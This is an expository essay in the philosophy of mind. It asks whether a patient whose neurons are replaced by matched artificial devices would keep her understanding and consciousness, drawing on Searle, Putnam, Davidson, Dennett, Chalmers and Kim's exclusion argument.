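Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes a theory that does consider what happens inside. According to conceptual role semantics, the meaning of a word or thought is its role in a person's perception, reasoning and decisions. The word "sugar" makes the patient think of sweetness, and seeing a bowl of white grains on a tea tray makes her think of the word. The role also includes effects the word would have in situations that never arise. For example, if her doctor forbade sugar, she would stop buying jam. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains, supporters look for meaning in what someone does with a word, not in what the word is made of or what accompanies it. On this view, a feeling that came with the word "sugar" would not be its meaning.

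The theory gains support from words that we can learn only together. Nobody can define "force", "mass" or "momentum" without using other terms from the group. Students learn them by using them to solve problems, and once they can do that, there seems to be nothing left to learn. "And" is a simpler case. Someone who is ready to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to infer each of these from the combined sentence, appears to know what "and" means.

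However, it is hard to say which parts of a word's role belong to its meaning. If they all do, the patient will mean something new by "sugar" when she learns that it damages teeth. Block (1998), in *Holism*, points out that this makes it hard to explain how people change their minds, because the sentence they reject today does not mean what it meant when they accepted it. Some philosophers reply that the two meanings need only be similar. Others count only part of the role as meaning, such as the most basic inferences.

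The patient's case does not depend on who is right about this, because matched devices preserve the whole role of each thought. Suppose her thought that sugar is sweet was a pattern of activity in a thousand neurons. A corresponding pattern in the devices now has the same causes and the same effects on the rest of her brain. By contrast, a computer that looked up her responses in spreadsheets would have her abilities, but might contain nothing that played the role of this thought.

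This works only if we describe the role in terms of cause and effect. Block notes that we can also describe an inference as a step between meaningful thoughts. Under that description, anyone who doubts that the devices preserve meaning will also doubt that she makes inferences. He prefers the causal description because the other risks explaining meaning in terms of meaning.

If understanding is an ability or a causal role, unit-level matching preserves it by definition. If a doorstop is whatever holds a door open, a rubber block that works as well as the wooden one it replaces is also a doorstop. It would then be contradictory to say that the patient keeps all the relevant abilities and roles but loses her understanding. Searle rejects both definitions, so this does not refute him.

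### Understanding as a connection with the world

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a problem for conceptual role semantics in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people call "water" is not H<sub>2</sub>O but another chemical that looks and tastes the same. A woman on Earth points at a glass and says "Here's a glass of water", and her double on Twin Earth says the same. Their brains are alike, so the word "water" has the same role in each. But the woman on Earth is talking about H<sub>2</sub>O, while her double is talking about the other liquid. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) defines externalism as the view that a person's environment partly determines what her thoughts mean.

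Several philosophers have tried to say which connections with the environment matter. Jerry Fodor held that a state gets its meaning from causal links to the things it represents. Fred Dretske also required a history of natural selection or learning that gave the state its content. He compared a state without that history to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but did not come from the right place.

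Donald Davidson illustrated the importance of history with a story in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks to his house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy. No one can tell the difference, but Davidson denies that Swampman can recognise the friends, because it has never met them, or that it means anything by "house", because it never learned the word. Davidson accepted that an artificial or accidental creature could think, but said that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history".

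The patient has much better connections with the world than Swampman does. She learned the word "sugar" as a child from people who were talking about sugar. That learning shaped her neurons, and the surgeons set each device to match the neuron it replaced. The devices therefore respond to the word as they do because she learned it, even though part of the causal chain runs through the surgeons' measurements. She also still has the same ears, sister and sugar bowl. So she has both the history and the links to the world that meaning may depend on.

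It seems too strict to read Dretske's view as requiring learning to have shaped the very parts that now produce the behaviour, which would exclude the chips because no lesson about sugar ever shaped them. A damaged recording restored by copying it onto a new disc is still a recording of the original concert, because the concert explains the pattern on the disc. Swampman's resemblance to Davidson has no such explanation, since it is an accident.

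We can make the patient more like Swampman by changing how the surgeons set the devices. Suppose a factory chose every setting at random and, by coincidence, every device matched the neuron it replaced. After a complete replacement, she would talk exactly as before, but her past would no longer explain why. Davidson would have reason to say that her words mean nothing until she has lived with them for a while. On that view, she would lose understanding without any change in behaviour, but silicon would not be the cause, because the same loss would follow if the accidental replacements were living cells. Her history would also have changed, so she would have lost more than her understanding.

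The type of connection may matter too. Replying to Searle in 1980, Fodor agreed that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought the right causal connections with the world could make the difference. He did not think connections passing through a man inside a robot's head were the right ones. Someone who shares his view could therefore accept that the patient understands but deny that Otto does, because Searle operates Otto's artificial neurons by radio.

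The usual objection to externalism concerns self-knowledge. The patient seems to know, without investigating, that her thoughts are about something. If only a being with the right past can have such thoughts, she could apparently work out by reflection alone that lightning did not create her a minute ago. Critics think nobody can know that this way. In reply to a related worry, Davidson argued that a thought can be an inner state, which a person knows about in the ordinary way, even if we identify it by its links to outside things. Similarly, sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

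### Understanding as conscious grasp

Searle rejected the view that meaning lies outside the head. He thought that a state with intentionality of its own must be at least potentially conscious. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, discusses this claim as Searle's Connection Principle, which holds that all unconscious intentional states are "in principle accessible to consciousness". Dennett's memory of his boyhood home meets this condition because he can bring it to mind, though he seldom does, whereas speakers cannot bring to mind in that way the rules of grammar that Noam Chomsky attributes to the brain. The philosopher Terry Horgan goes further and holds that genuine intentionality requires inner states with a felt character of their own.

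Much of a healthy brain's processing of the sound of the word "sugar" never becomes conscious. Searle would not count that processing as understanding, whether neurons or chips carried it out. On his view, understanding depends on whether the processing leads to a conscious grasp of the question.

Searle's main argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. The patient may want no sugar in her tea without thinking about sucrose, although table sugar is sucrose. Her links to the stuff in the bowl are the same however she thinks of it. Searle called this particular way of thinking of a thing the "aspectual shape" of the thought, and held that only conscious states could have it. Dennett did not see why an unconscious description could not do the same job. A supporter of conceptual role semantics can answer more specifically that "sugar" and "sucrose" lead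 the patient to different inferences and actions, so their roles differ even though both words refer to the same thing.

Tying understanding to experience also leads to odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical person who hears the question "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, but whose conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what she understood, she misunderstood the question and got it right anyway. One such episode might be an accident, but if it happened every day and she still paid the right amount in every shop, it would be hard to insist that she did not understand sums. People also say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, and it is not clear that this is a claim about what toddlers and dogs experience.

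Conscious understanding is the kind that unit-level matching leaves open in the patient's case. We can describe an input-output function in full without mentioning experience. We can also describe the roles of her thoughts and the history of her words without settling whether she is conscious of their meaning. The devices may preserve her conscious understanding, and perhaps the laws of nature even guarantee that they do, but this does not follow from the definition of matching.

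### Searle's step from understanding to consciousness

Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that consciousness had been the real issue all along. Applied to the patient, Searle's later reasoning would go like this:

1. Matching the input-output functions of her neurons is not enough to make her capable of consciousness.
2. Only a being that is capable of consciousness can have intentional states.
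3. Understanding her sister's question requires intentional states, such as thoughts about sugar.
4. So matching the input-output functions is not enough to make her understand the question.

The argument is valid. If matching were enough for understanding, then by premises 2 and 3 it would also be enough for a capacity for consciousness, which contradicts premise 1. Premise 3 is hard to reject, since a person who had no thoughts about sugar could hardly understand a question about it. The neuron-replacement arguments developed by Chalmers and others mostly concern premise 1.

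The Chinese Room does not support Premise 2, the step from understanding to consciousness. The man in the room is fully conscious but understands no Chinese. This suggests that consciousness is not enough for understanding, but not that it is necessary. Searle could answer that the man lacks a conscious grasp of the Chinese symbols in particular. That is true, but he also cannot use the symbols to talk about what he sees or wants, and we can't tell from the story which of these he would need in order to understand.

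Dennett complained in 1987 that Searle had confused the claim that manipulating symbols by rules cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce consciousness of meaning. When the man in the room reports that the symbols mean nothing to him, he is describing what he is aware of, so his report is evidence for the claim about consciousness. It supports the claim about meaning only if nothing can have meaning for a system unaware of that meaning.

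This complaint is fair against Searle's original argument, but less fair against his later work. In the Connection Principle, Searle explicitly claims that intentionality depends on access to consciousness, and he gives reasons for it. One can reject those reasons, as Dennett does, without accusing Searle of mixing up the two claims. Dennett's rival theory is that no one has what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, and that we attribute beliefs to people because this helps us predict what they will do. Attributing beliefs to the patient after her operation would help us predict her behaviour just as well.

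### Which sense the dispute needs

Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, a person with replaced neurons would go on speaking but stop meaning anything by it. If meaning something is an ability or a causal role, this cannot happen to a patient whose devices match her neurons. If meaning depends on history, it need not happen as long as the surgeons set the devices by copying her neurons. It could happen to her only if meaning something requires a conscious grasp of it.

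Searle therefore has to show both that the devices might not make the patient conscious and that she cannot understand without being conscious. A critic could accept the first claim and deny the second. On that view, the patient would still understand her sister, but without any conscious experience of doing so, which would be a serious loss.

Wernicke's aphasia does not show whether conscious grasp can disappear while a person's abilities remain intact. MK's stroke, for example, damaged his abilities. People who use "understanding" to mean an ability can still ask whether the patient is aware of what she is turning down when she says "No sugar, thanks".

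## Searle's case for behaviour without understanding

In his 1980 commentary, Pylyshyn objected that Searle's view implied that chips would make a person's words meaningless. Pylyshyn did not believe this himself, and he found the implication astonishing. Searle replied in the same issue of the journal and later used a similar story to argue for his own view.

### Pylyshyn's objection and Searle's answer

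Searle thought a program lacked certain causal powers, and Pylyshyn asked what those powers could be. If chips copy the input-output function of every brain cell and the powers still disappear, the powers must depend on fine details of the material. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Pylyshyn wrote that outsiders would still hear words, but for the speaker they would become "just certain noises that circuits caused you to make".

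Searle had compared intentionality with lactation, since nobody is surprised that only some materials can produce milk. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a chemical definition, and asked whether Searle thought the brain secreted intentionality too, so that a chemist could test a piece of tissue for it. He also asked whether the right material was neurons, proteins or carbon atoms, and said that engineers could use something else to simulate any level Searle named. Besides, the man in the Chinese Room has a brain made of the right material and still understands no Chinese.

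This last point barely weakens Searle's case. He can say that a brain has the power to produce understanding without saying that it understands every language. The question about levels is harder for him to answer, because he never identified the feature of neurons that produces understanding.

Searle replied that Pylyshyn had misstated the argument. Searle had argued only that running the right program did not guarantee intentionality, not that chips could never have it. If surgeons repaired a damaged brain with silicon, whether the silicon reproduced the electrochemical basis of intentionality would be an empirical question. Supporters of strong AI, by contrast, had to say that the chips would have intentionality whatever else was true of them, and that water pipes or paper clips running the same program would too.

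In 1980 Searle thought Pylyshyn's speaker might or might not stop meaning what she said, depending on what the chips did besides producing the right outputs. It is unclear what experiment could show whether she had stopped, because she would give the same answers either way. The experimenters would have to look at something other than her behaviour, and they would already need to know which features of a brain produce intentionality.

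### Otto's radio-controlled neurons

Another commentator in 1980, the philosopher John Haugeland, imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them firing. A demon who knows only English stimulates her neurons as if they had fired. Haugeland concluded that she would understand Chinese although her neurons no longer had the right causal powers. Searle agreed that she would understand, but said that her neurons still had those powers and only needed help. He added that any simulation that reproduces the brain's causes at a low enough level, rather than merely describing them, will also reproduce their effects, including intentionality.

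This rule is hard to apply to Otto, whose artificial neurons Searle operates by radio from the Chinese Room. Otto's own neurons are disabled, so Searle cannot say that they only need help. The devices reproduce some of the causes, since they release real neurotransmitters onto real cells. But between a signal's arrival and the release of neurotransmitters, a light goes on, Searle looks up a rule, and he turns a valve, none of which resembles the workings of a neuron. If Otto's understanding depends on how his neurons affect one another, it should survive, but if it depends on what happens inside each cell, it may not. Searle's phrase "low enough" does not specify which of these matters for understanding.

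Searle's own ignorance does not show that Otto lacks understanding, either. When the surgeons have fitted just one device, Searle has no idea what the conversation is about, but nearly all of Otto's brain is working normally and Otto surely understands his friends.

### Three endings to one operation

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle discusses a familiar thought experiment that he had used in lectures for years, in which silicon chips replace a brain. In his version, your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Doctors implant chips in your visual cortex, and you can see again. The deterioration continues, so they add more chips until your whole brain is silicon. Searle then describes three ways the operation might turn out.

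In the first case, you have the same sorts of thoughts, experiences and memories as before. The chips have copied both your brain's input-output functions and the mental states that normally lie between input and output.

In the second case, your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say, outside your control, that you see a red object. Eventually you have no conscious life at all, but everyone around you thinks you are fine.

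In the third story, your mind is unharmed but you gradually lose the ability to move. The chips keep your heart and lungs going. You hear the doctors decide that you are brain dead and might as well be unplugged, and you cannot tell them they are wrong. Searle notes that the chips are hardly necessary here, because cutting the motor nerves would have the same result. Some people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, are completely paralysed but fully conscious.

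All three endings concern consciousness, but the second is easy to adapt to the patient with failing neurons in Wernicke's area. She hears her sister's question as a string of sounds, then hears her own voice say "No sugar, thanks". This is closer to Pylyshyn's version, in which the speaker still hears the noises she makes and has lost only their meaning. In Searle's story, the patient eventually loses consciousness altogether.

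Searle did not think the first ending could really happen. He called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that anyone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons entirely in silicon. But he said this was a claim about the actual world, which nobody could establish by reasoning alone, and that he meant the stories to show only what is logically or conceptually possible. The stories therefore give no reason to expect the second ending from a real operation.

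Searle was sometimes more open to silicon. In 1990 he wrote that, for all anyone knew, it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of chips or vacuum tubes. Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of a book by Chalmers, again allowed for an artificial brain made of such materials, as long as it had at least the minimum causal powers that a brain needs to produce consciousness. He compared it to a diesel engine, which needs at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive the same car as fast. Searle said that this condition follows trivially from the fact that brains cause consciousness. That is correct, but because the condition is trivial, it doesn't help us decide whether any particular chip meets it.

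### The independence of consciousness and behaviour

Searle used the stories against philosophers who accept the first two claims below. He thought anyone who also accepts the third must give up the second.

1. Brains cause conscious mental states.
2. There is some conceptual or logical connection between conscious mental states and outward behaviour.
3. The brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement, so a system could have either consciousness or behaviour without the other.

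He called the result the principle of the independence of consciousness and behaviour. His examples are the fading mind, for behaviour without consciousness, and the paralysed patient, for consciousness without behaviour.

The argument does not depend much on the first claim. If a system really could have either consciousness or movement without the other, then neither logically requires the other, whatever causes them. The first claim mainly makes the third seem natural, because if a brain produces consciousness and movement as separate things, it is easy to imagine a brain that produces only one of them.

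The behaviourist Howard Rachlin, also replying to Searle in 1980, held a view that the paralysed patient refutes. He imagined connecting a human brain to a computer console through which it could not behave like a person. He said it would be ridiculous to call the result a thinking machine, because whatever cannot behave like a human being cannot, by definition, think. That is very hard to believe of a paralysed patient who is listening to the doctors.

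But a conceptual connection need not be so strict. Perhaps pain is, by definition, a state that usually makes people wince, or one that would make them wince if their nerves and muscles worked. The paralysed patient is consistent with both definitions. She is also consistent with functionalism, because her fear still makes her think about the doctors, and she would shout if her nerves could carry the signal.

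Searle nevertheless drew a conclusion about functionalism too, writing that behaviour, functional role and causal relations are all irrelevant to the existence of conscious states. To support the claim about functional role, he needs a case in which functional role stays the same but consciousness disappears. Only the fading mind could be such a case, and whether it is one depends on exactly what the chips copy.

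Searle offers a second thought experiment, about robots on a production line. The first robots are too clumsy for delicate work, so engineers who know how brains produce consciousness build slightly conscious ones, which do better. But the conscious robots are miserable, so the engineers try to design an unconscious robot that can make all the same discriminations, so that the unhappy ones can retire. Searle finds nothing incoherent in this project or in supposing that it succeeds.

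The project seems coherent. Engineers often find a second way to do a job, and the new robot in the story need not work like the old one inside. So the robots support only the claim that matching behaviour doesn't guarantee consciousness. Many functionalists would already accept this because of cases like Block's conversation machine.

### Three ways behaviour might matter

Searle held that behaviour can be evidence of a mental state, and an effect of it, without being part of what the state is. A person's behaviour is part of our evidence that she is in pain, for example, but being in pain does not consist in behaving in any particular way. Searle also held that consciousness normally helps to cause behaviour.

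Searle used his dog to explain the point about evidence. He was sure the dog was conscious, both because of how it behaved and because he could see that its eyes, ears and skin were much like his own and played a similar part in producing its behaviour. He relied on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. If you shout in the dog's ear, for example, it reacts as if it had heard a shout.

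Scientists might one day make this more precise. Searle imagines that they find a feature of the nervous system, *x*, that monkeys and dogs have and amoebas lack. Removing *x* always makes a person unconscious, and restoring it brings consciousness back. If scientists then found *x* in snakes but not in mites, he thinks they could reasonably conclude that snakes are conscious and mites are not. He expects the real biology to be more complicated, but the example shows how outside observers could have evidence about something that only the subject experiences.

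This method is less useful after neuron replacement. The patient's sister can still rely on the patient's behaviour, but not on a similarity between their brains. Searle said that his method gives sufficient conditions for attributing consciousness, not necessary ones. He was confident that his table and his computer were unconscious, but admitted that he could not prove it. For the same reason, a difference between the patient's chips and neurons would not prove that she was unconscious. If *x* turned out to be a pattern of signals between cells, matched chips would have it, but if it was a chemical process inside cells, they might not.

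According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle would attribute understanding to a robot that behaved exactly like a human being, but only until he learned that a computer in its head was following rules. Other people might not change their minds so readily. The encyclopedia mentions a television episode, described by the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which a man falls in love with an android even though he knows from the start what she is. The episode suggests that learning what someone is made of need not outweigh everything else we know about her, though it doesn't show that the android loves him. The sister has known the patient all her life, so she might not change her mind either.

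### What the chips copy in the second story

To explain how behaviour could continue while consciousness disappears, Searle stipulates that the chips "duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system". This requirement places no condition on what happens inside the brain and spinal cord, so it is much weaker than matching each neuron individually.

A toy brain with three cells shows the difference. When light reaches the eye, a relay cell fires. Its signal makes a speech cell produce the words "I see a red object" and stops an alarm cell from firing. In the dark the relay cell doesn't fire, so the alarm cell fires and makes the speech cell produce the words "I can't see anything".

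Now suppose the relay cell dies. The surgeons could run a chip directly from the eye to the mouth and disconnect the speech cell. If the chip produces the right words in the light and in the dark, the toy brain as a whole has the same input-output function as before. Alternatively, they could replace the relay cell with a chip that sends both neighbours the signals the cell used to send.

| In the light | Signal to the alarm cell | Alarm cell | Words |
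|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy brain | arrives | silent | "I see a red object" |
| Chip from eye to mouth | does not arrive | fires | "I see a red object" |
| Chip in the relay cell's place | arrives | silent | "I see a red object" |

With the chip that runs from eye to mouth, the alarm cell fires in the light but has no effect on the mouth. Three cells do not feel anything, but Searle's frightened patient seems to need the same arrangement, in which a living part of her brain registers that something has gone wrong while the chips handle the conversation without it. His stipulation allows this, and it also allows a brain that is just an enormous table of responses.

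Unit-level matching leaves much less room for Searle's case, because every surviving cell fires as it would have in a healthy brain. If the patient still became frightened, no cell would fire differently. Searle could reply that what a cell's firing contributes to experience depends on its surroundings, so the same firing that once accompanied calm sight might now accompany blindness and panic. That reply isn't contradictory, but it means the panic wouldn't affect what any cell did, which fits badly with his view that consciousness helps to control behaviour. Chalmers also objects that nothing in such a brain could embody the new wish to cry out.

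The end of the story does not face this difficulty, because once the last neuron is gone, nobody has to be frightened or want to cry out. We can suppose that the devices match at the unit level and that there is no experience at all. Nothing in the definition of matching so far rules this out. A closely matched version of Searle's story would therefore have no horrified witness, but it could still end with the loss of consciousness.

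Searle makes the loss easier to picture by suggesting that consciousness may depend on particular regions, such as the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. In his story, these regions are the ones that decay. But if the reticular formation supports consciousness by sending signals that keep the rest of the brain active, then chips that send the same signals to the surviving cortex would support it too. Searle needs the region to contribute something besides its signals. The fact that damage there causes unconsciousness would not prove this, since damage also stops the signals.

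In 1997 Searle stated the conclusion more broadly. He again imagined chips that reproduce a person's behaviour without the consciousness that usually goes with it. The resulting system might make the sounds "I fell in love with you at first sight" with no more feeling than a tape recorder. If we can imagine this, he argued, consciousness cannot be just a matter of "behavior or functional organization".

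The story supports the first half of that claim better than the second. A tape recorder makes the same sounds whatever anyone says to it, so it has neither the behaviour nor the organisation of a person in love. Searle also described a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like a brain inside. He said that it has the functional organisation without the consciousness. But in Chalmers's sense of the term, the robot would have that organisation only if its parts affected one another as the parts of a brain do.

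Searle again cited Guillain-Barré patients as people who are conscious although their functional organisation is inappropriate. But the disease attacks nerves outside the brain, so the parts of a patient's brain can go on affecting one another much as before. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's organisation would therefore expect the patient to stay conscious.

None of this shows that a matched brain must be conscious. Searle can describe one that is not, and he may be right that the description contains no contradiction. But his stories do not establish that a matched brain could lack consciousness, because in each of them the chips may be organised quite differently from the neurons they replace.

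### Imagining it from the inside

Searle tells readers to think about the operation from the first-person point of view. If you do, he says, you will see that you can imagine your behaviour staying the same while your conscious thoughts shrink to nothing.

This works well for the paralysed patient. You can imagine lying still, hearing the doctors and being unable to answer, and you can see that an observer might be completely wrong about you. It also works for the early part of the second story, where you can imagine the dimness, the fear and the unfamiliar sound of your own voice. But imagining these things does not show what your remaining neurons are doing. The experience you imagine would be the same whether the chips had bypassed part of your brain or matched it cell by cell, so imagining it is not evidence that matched chips would produce it.

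The last stage is even harder to imagine from your own point of view, because by then you no longer have any experience. You can imagine your experience fading until it is gone, but to imagine your body continuing the conversation afterwards, you have to switch to the doctors' point of view. They see the same thing in the story where your mind survives.

Searle says that the chips in his second story failed to produce conscious states. Dennett also objected that this does not follow from what you would notice, because another consciousness might be taking over your body while you fade. It would use your name, memories and skills, but it would not be you. The words you faintly heard would then be "not yours, but they are also not nobody's". Searle can hardly say that this is logically impossible, because his first story already includes a conscious mind made of silicon.

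If Dennett's version is correct, the patient's sister is talking to someone who understands the question about sugar but is not her sister. The operation would have separated the behaviour from the patient's understanding but not from all understanding, so the case would no longer be an example of behaviour without understanding, as Searle wanted it to be.

Searle has a fairly good reply. He stipulates that no consciousness remains in the system, which a thought experiment allows him to do. If the stipulation is coherent, behaviour without consciousness is logically possible. But he can't then claim that readers discover the absence of consciousness by imagining the operation from the inside, because they can discover only that their own experience has gone. Searle has to add that no one else's experience has replaced it, and a reader who doubts that the right chips could lack consciousness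 will doubt that this addition is coherent.

Dennett also complained that Searle leaves us no way to find out which story is true, because the doctors could never distinguish the patient whose mind has survived from the one whose mind has faded. Only the fading patient could know, and she could not tell them. Searle might answer that a mature neuroscience would give the doctors indirect evidence, as it would about snakes and mites. But his method would leave the question open if the chips lacked whatever feature causes consciousness in brains, since he does not claim that consciousness can be produced only the way brains produce it.

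Later in the same book, Searle suggests that consciousness evolved partly because it makes animals more flexible, sensitive and creative than unconscious mechanisms would be. Dennett seems to press too hard when he says this flatly contradicts the claim that behaviour and consciousness are independent. The two claims are consistent, because consciousness could be how evolution happened to produce flexible behaviour even if some other mechanism could logically do the same job. But Searle's suggestion does raise a problem about evidence. If flexible behaviour in animals usually comes from consciousness, then the fading patient, who hears her body talk as cleverly as ever, has some reason to suspect that a conscious mind is still producing the words.

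## How understanding could cause behaviour

Most people would say the patient turned down the sugar because she understood the question. Searle would have agreed, since he thought consciousness normally helps to cause behaviour. But a physiologist could explain her answer without mentioning understanding, by tracing signals from her ears through her neurons to her lips and tongue. If those signals were enough to produce the words, it is unclear what her understanding contributed.

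This problem arises even in a healthy brain with no artificial neurons. But how we solve it affects what we should expect from replacement neurons, because a device can do all of a neuron's work only if it reproduces whatever understanding contributed to that work.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2002), in *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, who aimed it at nonreductive physicalists. They believe that the physical facts fix all the facts about minds, but that mental properties are not themselves physical properties. Applied to the patient before her operation, the argument is roughly this:

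1. Her understanding of the question causes her lips to move.
2. If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. So some activity in her neurons, occurring as she understands the question, is enough to move her lips.
3. Her understanding is not the same thing as that activity, or as any other physical event.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing else at that time causes it too, unless the event is overdetermined. A house fire is overdetermined if lightning strikes just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish, and either would have burned the house down.
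5. The movement of her lips is not overdetermined.

These claims cannot all be true, because premises 2 to 5 imply that the neural activity moves her lips and her understanding does not, which contradicts premise 1.

Premise 2 is popular because physiologists have traced many movements back through muscles and nerves without needing to mention anything non-physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives several reasons for premises 4 and 5. One is that billions of people act for reasons hundreds of times a day, and it would be an enormous coincidence if each of those actions had two separate causes. Another is that once we have found a sufficient cause, we don't need to add a second.

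Kim also argued against the fallback view that understanding causes only other mental events, such as the patient's decision to refuse. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct his argument in *The “Supervenience Argument”*. The decision depends on some neural activity of its own, and Kim thought that understanding could cause the decision only by causing that activity. But the neural activity underlying her understanding is already enough to cause it, so her understanding and the neural activity underlying it again compete as causes.

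Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that Kim assumes, without saying so, that an event is something's having a property at a time. On this view, a mental event can be a physical event only if the mental property is a physical property. They think this comes close to assuming that nonreductive physicalism is false. Someone who walks at noon is also exercising at noon, and it seems natural to call this one event with two properties. The patient's understanding might likewise be one event with a mental property and a physical one.

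This weakens Kim's argument, but a similar worry remains. A heavy green pear tips a scale because of its weight, not its colour. Similarly, even if a single event in the patient's brain is both an understanding and a burst of firing, it may move her lips only because it is a burst of firing.

People who want to escape the contradiction must reject at least one premise. Identity theorists reject premise 3, interactionists reject premise 2, and epiphenomenalists reject premise 1. Philosophers who think that brain processes realise understanding usually keep the first three and reject premise 4.

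### Understanding as a brain process

If understanding is a brain process, then understanding and that process are a single cause of behaviour. Similarly, when lightning starts a fire, the lightning and the electrical discharge are one cause, because the lightning is the discharge. *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem* (Robb, 2013) defends this view. The main argument for it is that understanding can then cause everything the neural activity causes, without requiring gaps in physiology or extra causes.

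The main problem with the identity theory is that it implies a hungry shark could not want fish in the same sense as a hungry person, because their brains are so different. Some identity theorists accept this and say that "wanting fish" names several states, one for each kind of brain. Robb instead distinguishes a type, which many creatures can share, from its instance in one creature, which does the causing. Each instance is physical, but very different instances can belong to the same mental type. His critics reply with the question about the pear, asking whether the instance has its effects because it is mental or because it is physical.

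Whether the patient still understands after the operation depends on which process her understanding is. Suppose it is a chemical process inside living neurons. Before the operation, this process helped to make the neurons fire, so her understanding caused her answers. The devices lack this process, but something else inside them sends the same signals, so she says the same words and understands nothing. Different causes can have the same effect, as when a candle and an electric lamp light the same page. Understanding could therefore cause our behaviour without being necessary for it.

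Now suppose her understanding is a pattern of signals among her neurons, whatever they are made of. The matched devices produce the same pattern, so she still understands her sister. On this version of the identity theory, the devices can't produce the same behaviour without understanding if each one matches the neuron it replaces.

Kim's own position leads to a similar conclusion about beliefs and desires. He thought scientists could reduce such a state to physical processes by defining it by its causal role, finding what plays that role, and explaining how it does so. In the patient's head, devices now play the role that neurons used to play. But Kim did not think this method worked for qualia, and he suggested we might have to accept that they cause nothing. If understanding a question is like having a belief, the patient still understands, and her understanding can still affect what she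 says. If understanding also requires a felt grasp of the words, then on Kim's view that felt part might cause nothing.

### Understanding as something a brain process realises

Functionalists can say that the activity in the patient's neurons realises her understanding. This means that the activity plays the causal role that defines understanding but is not identical to her understanding. Her understanding is then the higher-level property of being in some state that plays this role.

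The main argument for this answer is that a state and its realiser are too closely related to compete as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of Gus, who steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both hurt her, but nobody thinks that the foot's role rules out Gus's, or that the toe was injured twice. Similarly, the neural activity may have all the powers that the understanding has and some extra ones, such as the power to affect a nearby electrode. The activity would then move the patient's lips through powers that it shares with her understanding.

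Some philosophers go further and argue that the patient's understanding is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern of firing, because a cause has to make a difference to its effect. If she had not understood the question, she would not have refused the sugar. But if that exact pattern had not occurred, a slightly different one might have realised the same understanding, and she would still have refused. So her understanding makes the difference to whether she refuses, and the exact pattern explains the finer details of how her tongue moves.

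Kim objected that this kind of dependence is not enough for causation. If a knife had cast no shadow, there might have been no wound either, but the shadow did not cut anyone. He thought a cause has to produce its effect, for example by pushing it or passing energy to it. His critics answer that modern physics does not use this notion. The shadow example still shows that we need to know why an effect depends on something before we call that thing a cause.

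The main problem is that "realises" may only name the relation we want, without explaining it. If the powers of the patient's neurons produce every movement of her lips, we could be crediting her understanding with effects it does not have. Some philosophers accept a version of this, holding that mental properties help us to explain behaviour but physical properties cause it.

This explanation may also be circular. If understanding a question is defined as being in a state that makes people answer sensibly, then "she answered sensibly because she understood" seems to mean only that something that makes people answer sensibly made her answer sensibly. The statement can still be true, just as it is true that the cause of a fire caused the fire. But we can explain the fire further by naming its cause, such as a match. The functionalist can name the neural activity, but this again makes it seem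 that the activity, rather than the understanding, causes the answer.

Whatever we think of these problems, the prediction is that the patient's understanding will affect her behaviour just as it did before. The matched devices play the same roles as her neurons did, so they realise the same understanding.

### Understanding as a further force

Descartes thought that the mind was not physical, but that it could move the body by making small changes in the pineal gland, a structure deep in the brain. In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how something with no size or surface could push anything. Interactionists today do not have to believe in souls. Many are emergentists, who think that a system as complex as a brain has new properties with effects of their own. Like Descartes, they believe that the mind makes neurons do things that physical causes alone would not.

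This view is attractive because it takes literally our belief that understanding makes a difference. On this view, if the patient had not understood, her lips would have stayed still or moved differently, even if everything physical had been the same at that moment. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who was not a follower of Descartes, argued that if premise 2 threatens our everyday explanations, we should give up the premise.

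Interactionism requires some neurons to fire when their chemistry alone would keep them silent, or to stay silent when it would make them fire. Nobody has found neurons that do this. Critics often add that a non-physical influence would violate conservation of energy, but the philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem for interactionists, because physiologists should be able to detect a redistribution that has no physical cause.

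Suppose interactionism is true, and a neuron in the patient's Wernicke's area fires when its charge reaches 10. When her sister asks about sugar, signals from neighbouring neurons bring the charge to 6, and the patient's understanding adds the other 4. The surgeons then replace the neuron with a chip that copies its chemistry perfectly but that understanding cannot affect. The chip reaches only 6 and does not fire. If this happens in enough places, she will begin to hesitate or give strange answers. Swobe expected roughly this kind of failure when he argued that devices without experience could not keep behaving like neurons.

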